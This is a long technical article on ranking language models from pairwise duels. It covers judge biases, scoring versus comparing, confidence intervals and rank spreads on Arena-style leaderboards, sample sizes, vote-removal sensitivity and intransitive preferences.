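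After a correction for length and formatting like Arena's, the detailed version of Llama scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, at 39.8% against 41.7%. On the November 2024 list, the correction moved o1-mini from first place to fourth and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third to first. o1-mini's answers were about twice as long as Claude's.

Favouritism towards a judge's own family looks smaller. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, five OpenAI models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking, and four Claude models one place lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro left the OpenAI models on average 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and the Claude models 0.5 places higher, and raised rho with the human ranking to 0.965. Nine models are too few to estimate the bias precisely, but a panel of judges from different developers is an inexpensive precaution.

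Remeli and Hardt corrected their rankings for style and model family, and neither correction changed the order much. In 58% of their duels both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner, yet a ranking from those duels alone still had a tau of 0.68 with accuracy. This is partly because of a fault they call echo, in which a model repeats itself after giving its final answer. Adding echo to answer A cut o3's preference for it from 65% to 29%. Weaker models echo more, so penalising echo happened to favour the accurate ones. When only one answer was right, echo had little detectable effect, though that test had just 108 pairs. None of these models was trained to please the judge, and if a developer trained one to do so, polish could stop being a sign of accuracy.

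### Should the judge compare answers or score each alone?

An evaluator can also show the judge one answer at a time. In one prompt, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks the judge for a score from 0 to 100 based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The answer with the higher score wins the duel. For *m* models, this takes *m* judgments per question instead of *m*(*m* − 1)/2, and the scores don't depend on which other models are in the pool.

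Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tried both methods on three sets of answer pairs with human verdicts. In the 319 adversarial pairs, one answer followed the instruction and the other looked better but didn't. The other two sets, MT-Bench and RewardBench-Chat, contained ordinary chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones:

| Judge | Adversarial: scoring | Adversarial: comparing | MT-Bench: scoring | MT-Bench: comparing | RewardBench: scoring | RewardBench: comparing |
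|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 | 76 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 | 89 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 | 90 | 94 |

Scoring did better than comparing on every adversarial row and worse on all the others. The MT-Bench gap may exaggerate the advantage of comparing, because the judge gave whole-number scores there and equal scores counted as ties. On RewardBench-Chat, where the researchers used finer scores and allowed no ties, the gap was smaller for three of the four judges.

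Jeong and colleagues then read 100 wrong verdicts for which the judge had written its reasons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chosen it anyway. In one case, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a list of many applications over a single example about a robot vacuum cleaner because the list was broader.

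Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write a critique of each answer separately before comparing the two. On the adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. On MT-Bench, scores stayed within about three points of those from ordinary comparison. An evaluator can reuse each critique in every duel involving that answer, which limits the extra computation.

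Tripathi and colleagues measured how often a change of tone reversed a judge's verdict. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each of four open judges preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, and 9% when it scored them separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost equal effects.

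That 35% isn't purely an error rate, because a more confident or more polite answer may be better for some readers, and some pairs were probably so close that any rewrite could have changed the verdict. A second experiment avoids the first problem by using formatting rules that a program can check. When both answers obeyed every rule, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. They mostly chose the answer with the more assertive, elaborate or flattering tone, although the prompt asked only about format. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar with two small GPT judges, which gave pairs of answers nearly equal average scores but still named winners in duels, and often picked a different winner when the duel was repeated.

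A stable ranking can still be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues also took six models and rewrote the answers of the three ranked lowest. These models rose sharply in the ranking from duels but much less in the ranking from scores. But the ranking from scores had put GPT-4 in the bottom three, behind Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

GenArena, by contrast, found an advantage for comparing over scoring. Li, Qu and colleagues used judges that read both images and text, and checked their choices against human ones. With Qwen3-VL 8B as the judge, comparing instead of scoring raised accuracy from 49.1% to 60.5% on generated images, from 58.3% to 83.7% on one set of edited images, and from 57.0% to 61.5% on one set of videos. Comparisons were also more repeatable. Over five runs, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency, rose from 0.73 to 0.86 on one dataset and from 0.52 to 0.66 on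 another. However, one specially trained judge did slightly worse on edited images when comparing than when scoring.

The ranking result from the same study is weaker evidence. The ranking from duels had a rho of 0.86 with Arena's human ranking, and the ranking from scores had a rho of 0.36, but the test covered only seven models. GPT-4.1 gave the scores and Qwen3-VL 8B judged the duels, so the two rankings differed in judge as well as method.

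GenArena's judge had the opposite problem and called too many ties. When Li, Qu and colleagues allowed ties, it called one in nearly 40% of the cases where people saw a winner, and it matched the human choice in only 54.9%. When they forced it to choose, it matched the human choice in 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it matched people on about three-quarters of the former ties, so it had often called a tie when it could pick the better image.

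Remeli and Hardt's benchmarks offer a third test. They had each judge either compare two answers or mark each one correct or incorrect, and measured Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking:

| Judge | Average: comparing | Average: marking | SimpleQA: comparing | SimpleQA: marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
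| Gemma 3 27B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

The methods are nearly equivalent for capable judges. On SimpleQA, which only o3 could answer reasonably well, comparing was better for three of the four weak judges. The exception was Gemma, which marked 91% of attempted answers correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models. Marking answers right or wrong is cruder than scoring them from 1 to 7, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

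A simple model can reconcile most of these results. Let *q* be the better answer's lead in quality, *f* its lead in superficial appeal, *b* the weight that the judge gives to appeal, and σ the noise in its judgment. The chance of a correct verdict is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q + b f}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of that value. Comparing seems to reduce σ, because the judge applies one standard to both answers at once, but it also seems to increase *b*, because differences in tone stand out side by side.

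Suppose, for illustration, that *q* = 1, with *b* = 0.6 and σ = 0.5 for comparing, and *b* = 0.2 and σ = 2 for scoring. If both answers are equally appealing, comparing is right 98% of the time and scoring 69%. If the worse answer is much more appealing (*f* = −2), comparing drops to 34% and scoring only to 62%. Adversarial tests consist entirely of pairs in which the worse answer is much more appealing, whereas pairs of ordinary chatbot answers or images are mostly closer to the equally appealing case. When *q* is near zero, as in the tests with equally good answers, the result depends on tone and noise.

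Comparison is therefore the better default for ordinary outputs, especially with a weak judge or when differences are easier to see side by side. Separate scoring suits tasks with explicit rules, and models whose developers may have trained them to impress the judge. It worked very well in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), where Qwen2.5 72B scored texts one at a time. Its scores had a rho of 0.91 with strengths computed from human comparisons, compared with 0.85 for experts' direct scores. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), giving 11 open models a reference answer raised their average scoring accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. The gap between comparison and separate scoring was small for the best judges in these experiments, and it may be smaller still for the stronger models of late 2026.

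### Correcting machine verdicts with a few human ones

Whichever method an evaluator chooses, a small set of human votes can reveal how far the judge's preferences differ from people's. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, use such votes to correct the ranking. They start with a large set of duels that only the judge has decided, and a small set that both the judge and people have decided. For each language model, the estimated win rate among human voters is

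$$\hat{\theta} = \lambda\,\bar{j}_{\text{large}} + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{small}} - \lambda\,\bar{j}_{\text{small}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{j}$ is the model's win rate according to the judge, $\bar{h}$ is its win rate according to people, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the judge. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge gives a model a 62% win rate on the large set. On the small set, the judge gives it 60% and people give it 54%. The judge's win rate is six points too high on the small set, so subtracting six points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 56%.

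The method then computes a joint confidence region for all the win rates. It counts A as clearly better than B only if A's win rate is higher everywhere in that region. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. If two of 12 models are clearly better and seven clearly worse, the model could be anywhere from third to fifth. Chatzi and colleagues call this range a rank-set, another name for a rank spread. With enough human votes, the spreads of all the models together contain the true human ranking at least as often as the evaluator chooses, such as 95% of the time. This holds even for a bad judge, though the spreads are then wider.

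A test of the method used 14,947 Chatbot Arena duels between 12 language models. Each trial used 6,336 duels, with human votes on only 990 of them, and the results were compared with the ranking from human votes on all 6,336. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the spreads were narrow but often wrong. The most likely place differed from the place in the human ranking for seven of the 12 models, including the top two. With the correction, it differed for three.

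The judge's agreement with people limits how many human votes the correction can save. For evenly matched models without ties, a judge that agrees with people on a share *a* of duels has a correlation of ρ = 2*a* − 1 with them. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, *n* human votes then give only as much precision as *n*/(1 − ρ²) human votes alone. At 75% agreement, 100 human votes are equivalent to 133, and at 90% they are equivalent to 278. This may be why adding verdicts from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus improved on using the 990 human votes alone, while adding verdicts from GPT-3.5 didn't.

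The guarantee also requires the duels judged by humans and those judged by machine to come from the same mix of prompts and models. If a site collected its human votes on casual chat and then used the machine judge mostly on programming questions, the correction would measure the judge's bias on chat rather than on programming.

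## How certain is a rank, and how many duels does it take?

A leaderboard's scores depend on who happened to vote, what they asked and which models the site drew for each duel, so another month of votes on the same models would give slightly different scores. Arena once tested the same model twice under separate entries, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena noted in a reply to critics that this 15-point gap is well within the margins of error, ±27 and about ±20.

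Such a margin usually describes a 95% confidence interval. If an evaluator collected a new set of votes many times and computed an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

### Two ways to compute an interval

The bootstrap simulates that repetition. Each round draws *N* votes at random with replacement from the original *N*, so some votes appear several times and others not at all, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the new set. After several hundred rounds, each language model has one score per round, and the middle 95% of its scores form its interval.

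The closed-form method needs only one fit. It estimates the variances of the log-strengths with a formula known as the sandwich:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{s}) \approx H^{-1} B\, H^{-1} \qquad H = \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,x_t x_t^\top \qquad B = \sum_t (y_t - p_t)^2\,x_t x_t^\top$$

Here $x_t$ is the row for duel *t*, with +1 for one model and −1 for the other, $y_t$ is the result and $p_t$ is the fitted chance of winning. One strength is fixed to set the scale. *H* measures how much information the duels provide, and *B* measures how far the votes differed from the predictions. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, *B* and *H* are nearly equal and the formula reduces to $H^{-1}$. The full sandwich still gives valid intervals for the best-fitting strengths when Bradley–Terry is only roughly right, provided there are many independent votes.

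Chiang and colleagues tried the bootstrap and the sandwich method in simulations and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. The site's older public code still used the bootstrap, which refits the model for every round. LMArena's newer Arena-Rank package uses closed-form intervals instead, which is part of why it runs more than 30 times as fast.

In the simplest case, a language model has *n* evenly matched duels against opponents of known strength. Then *H* is *n*/4, the standard error of the log-strength is $2/\sqrt{n}$, and the 95% margin on the Elo scale is about $681/\sqrt{n}$ points. A thousand votes give a margin of ±22 points, and halving it takes four times as many votes. In early September, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly copy of Arena's rankings, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 1,504 ± 11 from 2,906 votes. By late November,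 the model had a score of 1,503 ± 5 from 22,408 votes.

Neither method corrects for a bias that voters share, such as a taste for long answers.

### Arena's rank spread

A margin on a score doesn't directly give a margin on a rank, because a model's rank also depends on its neighbours' scores. In November 2025 LMArena published a new ranking method that adds a rank spread to each model's place. Arena defines the two ends as follows:

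- The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

The best rank assumes that this model's true score is at the top of its interval while everyone else's is at the bottom, and the worst rank assumes the reverse. IT之家 gives the scores, margins and vote counts for the top ten on the text list in the week of 16–22 November 2026. The last two columns follow from them:

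| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Interval | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,262 | 1,517–1,537 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 1,515–1,525 | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 1,504–1,522 | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 1,505–1,517 | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 1,500–1,512 | 3 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,315 | 1,500–1,508 | 3 |
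| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 ± 9 | 5,216 | 1,494–1,512 | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ± 3 | 84,188 | 1,500–1,506 | 3 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,503 ± 5 | 22,408 | 1,498–1,508 | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 1,497–1,505 | 3 |

Carbon's lower end is 1,517. Only Argon and Neon have upper ends above that, so Carbon's spread is 1–3. Argon's lower end is 1,515, and Carbon, Neon and Muse Wonder all have upper ends above that, so Argon's spread is 1–4. Both results assume that no model below tenth place has an unusually wide interval. Rounding could also change the results, because Muse Wonder's upper end and Carbon's lower end are both 1,517 to the nearest point.

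Neon, which was new that week, could rank anywhere from first to tenth or lower. The models in places 7 to 10 are within two points of each other, so their order means almost nothing. Opus 4.6 has sixteen times as many votes as Fable 5.2, but their scores are the same to the nearest point.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to separate them, because one score is unlikely to be much too high while the other is much too low. Argon leads Muse Wonder by 9 points. If their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is $\sqrt{5^2 + 6^2}$, or about 8 points, so Argon is probably ahead even though the intervals overlap. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds its rank sets from intervals for score differences.

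The large number of models has the opposite effect. Among 427 95% intervals, about 21 should miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee covering every rank at once requires a correction that widens the intervals. They plotted the scores with and without this correction because the corrected intervals are so conservative. The margins in the November table are close to $681/\sqrt{n}$, so they appear to be uncorrected. A standard correction for 427 models would roughly double them, and about eight of the top ten models, instead of four, could then be first.

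Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, even when their score intervals do not. Argon's spread reaches down to fourth place and that of Opus 5.5 starts at third, so the two count as tied, although Argon's whole score interval is above that of Opus 5.5. Comparing the scores and margins directly is a better way to see whether one model is clearly ahead of another.

Rankings for a single subject are much less certain because they are based on fewer votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Arena's mathematics list in October 2026. The first-placed model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

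### What a close call costs

The 7-point gap between Carbon and Argon corresponds to a 51% win rate. Suppose that an evaluator lets two such models duel each other directly and ignores ties. With *n* duels and a win rate of *p*, the 95% margin on the win rate is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Setting the margin equal to the lead over 50% gives the number of duels:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.2499}{0.01^2} \approx 9{,}600$$

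Even then, the interval will exclude 50% only about half the time, because the observed win rate will fall below 51% in about half of such evaluations. Raising that chance to 80%, which statisticians call 80% power, requires replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 in the calculation, which gives about 19,600 duels.

| True win rate | Lead in points | Duels for 50% power | Duels for 80% power | Duels for 90% power |
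|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 9,600 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,400 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 380 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 96 | 196 | 263 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of duels needed. These counts include only decisive duels. In the Arena log mentioned earlier, about 36% of votes went to neither model, and at that rate 19,600 decisive duels would take about 30,500 votes.

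Most of Carbon's votes come from duels with other models, which give less information about how it compares with Argon. For two close models, one direct duel gives about as much information as four duels against third parties. Carbon's margin would have to shrink to about ±5 to separate a 7-point gap on the leaderboard from zero, assuming Argon's margin stays at ±5. Judging by the other rows, that would take more than 20,000 votes, about five times as many as Carbon had.

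*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the 90% column as a rule of thumb, $n \approx 2.63/\delta^2$, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes in early Chatbot Arena data, 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time, so 26 votes would have been enough. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can run them, 41% of pairs had win rates between 40% and 60%.

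Lee's main warning is that a study that finds no difference between models is often too small to detect one, and that its result is not evidence that the models are equal. This is sound advice for any developer testing whether a new version is an improvement, since successive versions tend to perform similarly.

The paper's suggestion of a small pilot study is less helpful. In its example, one model wins 56% of 50 duels, and the rule then gives 731 duels as the number needed. But the margin of error on that 56% is about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could be 52%, which would need 6,600 duels, or 65%, which would need about 120. Deciding in advance the smallest difference that matters, and using that as δ, is safer.

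Lee also argues that curated questions make models easier to tell apart, citing MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with expert judges. However, in the paper's figures, the median win rate is closer to 50% on MT-Bench (78.5%) than on Arena (82%). MT-Bench covers only six models, so these figures don't settle the question.

### Checking the results more than once

These calculations all assume that the evaluator looks at the results once, after a number of duels fixed in advance. But visitors check a public leaderboard every week, and a developer may stop a test as soon as its model is clearly ahead. Each additional look increases the chance of mistaking luck for a real difference. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times. Methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30–51%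 of runs.

Their remedy uses imaginary bets. It applies to benchmarks on which all models answer the same questions, but duels can illustrate the principle. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets 2% of their money on A in every duel, at even odds. If A is no better than B, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. An evaluator can therefore check after every duel and declare A better once the gambler has 20 dollars.

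If A really wins 51% of the time, this takes about 15,000 duels on average. The 2% stake is best for that win rate, but nobody knows the win rate beforehand, so Khosravi and Huo average several gamblers with different stakes.

A simple way to cover all ordered pairs of 427 models at once is to raise the target from 20 dollars to about 3.6 million. The money grows exponentially, so reaching that target for the pair takes only about five times as many duels, or 75,000.

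### Which pairs should meet?

A site that chooses its pairs well can get more out of each vote. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more duel would narrow its interval:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of duels that pair *a* has had, and $\hat\sigma_a^2$ is the estimated variance of a single result. If two pairs have the same variance but one has had 100 duels and the other 400, the first is about eight times as likely to be chosen next. Evenly matched pairs are also more likely to be chosen than lopsided ones, because their results vary more.

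In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, this rule needed 4,400 duels to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, whereas random selection needed 6,800. For the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranking, it needed 16,400 duels instead of 17,200, only 5% fewer. The fit already combines information from many pairs, so it matters less if one pair has few duels. Arena therefore lost little when it moved to its current, mostly uniform policy.

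Unequal sampling can also distort the scores. When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the fitted strengths are a compromise between pairs, and the pairs that meet most often have the most influence on it. Sargent and colleagues point out that two sites with the same voters could then publish different rankings even with unlimited votes. The solution is the reweighting that Arena uses, which divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing its pair:

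$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_s \sum_t \frac{1}{P(a_t)}\; \ell\big(y_t,\; p_t(s)\big)$$

where ℓ is the usual Bradley–Terry error. A vote on a pair that the site draws half as often counts twice as much. The cost is precision, because a few heavily weighted votes can decide a model's score. If half of the votes have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 4, 1,000 votes are worth about 735 equally weighted ones.

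When earlier votes influence which pairs come next, the duels are no longer independent, and ordinary confidence intervals can fail. PP-Rank, a method from Sargent and colleagues, accounts for this by recording the probability of choosing each pair when it is drawn. It also adds verdicts from a language-model judge, corrected with human votes. In simulations, it cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. Sargent and colleagues also prove that a site has to keep drawing some pairs at random unless the judge is perfect.

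Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, use the sorting algorithm Quicksort to choose the pairs. Quicksort picks one competitor at random as a pivot and compares all the others with it. It puts the losers in one group and the winners in another, then repeats the process within each group. With *m* competitors, this takes on the order of *m* log *m* duels. For 427 models, that is roughly 4,000 duels, compared with 90,951 for every possible pair.

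One upset can put a model in the wrong group, so Maystre and Grossglauser sort the list repeatedly. An evaluator can then fit Bradley–Terry to all the duels. The method works because later rounds mostly compare models of similar strength, whose duels are the most informative. On three datasets, it matched much more complicated methods and did clearly better than choosing pairs at random.

They also prove that if strengths follow the Bradley–Terry model and are about evenly spread, repeated sorting puts nearly every competitor in the right place with far fewer duels than random selection. The number of repetitions in the proof grows with the fifth power of log *m*, which is about 8,000 for 427 models. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from their experiments, which used at most about ten repetitions.

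Sorting suits a laboratory with a fixed list of models and a judge available on demand. It suits a public site less well, because new models arrive all the time and readers care mostly about the top of the list. Even with sorting, it takes thousands of duels to rank two adjacent models when one beats the other only 51% of the time.

### How few votes can change first place?

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the leader from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) studied the same votes and changed the leader by removing five or reversing three.

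Trying every possible set of votes would take forever, so both studies estimate each vote's influence. Removing vote *t* changes the fitted strengths by approximately

$$\Delta \hat{s} \approx -H^{-1} x_t\,(y_t - p_t)$$

with the same symbols as in the sandwich formula. The last factor is the surprise, the difference between the result and the prediction. The method finds the votes that do most to keep one model ahead of another, removes them and refits the model to check that the order has really changed. Huang and colleagues needed less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

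The two votes were upsets in which the second-placed model lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and to a model ranked 45th. Suppose a model has 5,000 duels with an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, which makes its entry in *H* about 1,000. Removing a loss in a duel it had a 95% chance of winning raises its log-strength by 0.95/1,000, or about 0.17 Elo points. If removing two such losses was enough to change first place, the leader was probably ahead by well under one Elo point.

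The same test on other data gives very different numbers:

| Data | Votes or games | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, machine judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
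| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

Each number is an upper limit, because the search can miss a smaller set that would also work. For example, on WebDev Arena one study found a set of 179 votes to remove, while the other found a set of 18. Reversing a vote takes away a win and adds a loss, so it often has the same effect as removing two votes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the runner-up, Claude-v1. Chatbot Arena had 64 models, with two versions of the same model at the top. A fair test of the explanation would use the same models on both platforms.

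The small percentages are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers chose the votes for their effect on the ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and in every trial on the other data they tested. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that up to 30 random changes barely affected the overall order.

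Even a statistically significant lead depends on a small share of the votes. In *n* direct duels between two models, a lead becomes significant when the winner has about $2\sqrt{n}$ more wins than losses, and removing that many of its wins erases the lead. That is 2% of 10,000 duels but only 0.2% of a million. As a site collects more votes, removing a smaller percentage of them is enough to undo a just-significant result, although the evidence is no weaker.

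Rankings are harder to change when the margins of error are taken into account. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test at one boundary in each list, such as between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, but required the lower model's whole interval to end up above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, the number of removals needed rose from 2 to 19, and the number of reversals from 1 to 12.

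Nineteen removals is still surprisingly few. The average model in that set had about 1,800 votes, which gives a margin of about ±16 points, and separating two such models should take roughly 70 removals. One of the models at that boundary may have had far fewer votes.

Huang and colleagues also tested Arena's older rule, which gave every model its best possible rank and so let several share first place. Removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed which models shared first place. They argue that a confidence interval estimates how much the scores would vary with a new random sample of votes, while their influence test shows whether a few particular votes decide the result. The influence test is useful even when the intervals are satisfactory, because an evaluator can read the votes it finds and see whether they come from a careless voter, a broken prompt or a real weakness in the model. It also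 indicates how few votes someone would need to manipulate the ranking.

A site can itself cause larger changes by retiring a model. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every vote involving the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena set, they removed 6.2% of the votes, and 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. On MT-Bench, deleting the most influential model removed 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the others.

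The same influence scores can show which new duels would be most useful. Twelve duels chosen this way narrowed a target model's interval by less than 1%, but on average they narrowed it more than duels chosen by an Arena-style rule did, and far more than random ones.

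## What happens when preferences run in a circle?

Suppose voters prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60% of duels. No ranking can agree with all three results, because whichever model comes first loses to one of the others. If every pair meets equally often, each model wins half of its duels, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength. It then predicts a 50% chance for every pair, which is off by ten percentage points. More votes would narrow the margins of error, but the three scores would remain equal.

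An uneven schedule does more damage. Suppose that A and B meet 300 times and the other two pairs 100 times each:

| | Wins | Duels | Win rate | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 400 | 55% | 1,020 |
| C | 100 | 200 | 50% | 1,000 |
| B | 180 | 400 | 45% | 980 |

C now ranks above B, although B beat C 60–40. A comes first only because the site scheduled A's favourable pairing three times as often as the others. If B and C had met 300 times instead, B would have come first. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that Elo ratings depend on who plays whom when preferences aren't transitive. Arena's reweighting would restore the three-way tie here, but the tied scores would still mispredict every pair.

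### Weak and strong transitivity

Write $p_{ij}$ for the chance that *i* beats *j*. Statisticians distinguish several versions of transitivity, and two of them matter most for rankings. Both apply whenever $p_{ij} \geq \tfrac12$ and $p_{jk} \geq \tfrac12$:

$$\text{weak: } p_{ik} \geq \tfrac12 \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

A coherent ranking needs at least weak stochastic transitivity. If it holds, the models can be listed so that each has at least an even chance of beating any model below it. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that if A is favored over B and B over C, A's advantage over C must be at least as large as either of those advantages. Bradley–Terry strengths always satisfy the strong version, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

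Real win rates can satisfy the weak version but not the strong one. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 90% of the time. The order A, B, C matches the majority result for every pair. But if every pair duels equally often, B wins 69.5% of its duels and A only 51%, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) shows that fitted strengths give the right order under strong transitivity but can give the wrong one under weak transitivity. Under strong transitivity, a model that beats B also does at least as well as B against every third model, so its total score can't be lower than B's. Weak transitivity doesn't guarantee this, so a ranking can be wrong even when the data contain no circle.

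### Circles among consistent voters

Majority preferences can run in a circle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Three voters with the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B produce the same kind of 2–1 circle as the three graded questions described earlier. This is the Condorcet paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses it to show that no single score per answer can represent such a majority.

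For each majority in the circle to be exactly 60%, only 60% of voters need to split evenly between those three orders, if everyone else votes at random. The same arithmetic applies if the three orders belong to three kinds of prompt, so one person could produce the circle by ranking the models differently for code, poetry and tax.

### How often circles occur

There is little evidence of circles in human votes. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested about 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 language models and rejected the Bradley–Terry model (*p* = 0.001). However, votes can depart from the Bradley–Terry curve without forming a circle, as they do when easy and hard prompts are mixed. Daynauth and colleagues' count of triples is also inconclusive because it doesn't separate circles from triples that a ranking method put in the wrong order.

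Tang and colleagues compared Elo's predictions with those of two systems that can represent circles. One gives each competitor several numbers instead of one, and the other records a win rate for each pair. On Arena votes, Elo had the lowest average prediction error, at 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 for the several-number system and 0.6619 for the pairwise one. On the card game Hearthstone, both of the other systems had lower errors than Elo (0.6847 and 0.6853, against 0.6898).

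Both datasets average about 180 games per possible pair, so a shortage of data doesn't easily explain the difference. If Arena votes contained circles as pronounced as Hearthstone's, the flexible systems should probably have gained there too. But many Arena pairs have few votes, and small circles among closely matched models could have gone undetected.

Language-model judges produce circles more visibly, at least on single prompts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), two judges compared the answers of three models at a time on the AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were circular on 4% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were circular on 21–23% of prompts, whatever the gap. Deciding the three comparisons by coin flip would give a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5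 Turbo's verdicts were hardly more coherent than chance. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its preferences changed when the two answers swapped places.

Most circles disappear when verdicts are averaged over many prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 models with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. No three models formed a circle when the verdicts were averaged over all prompts, but smaller inconsistencies remained. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched head to head, yet GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

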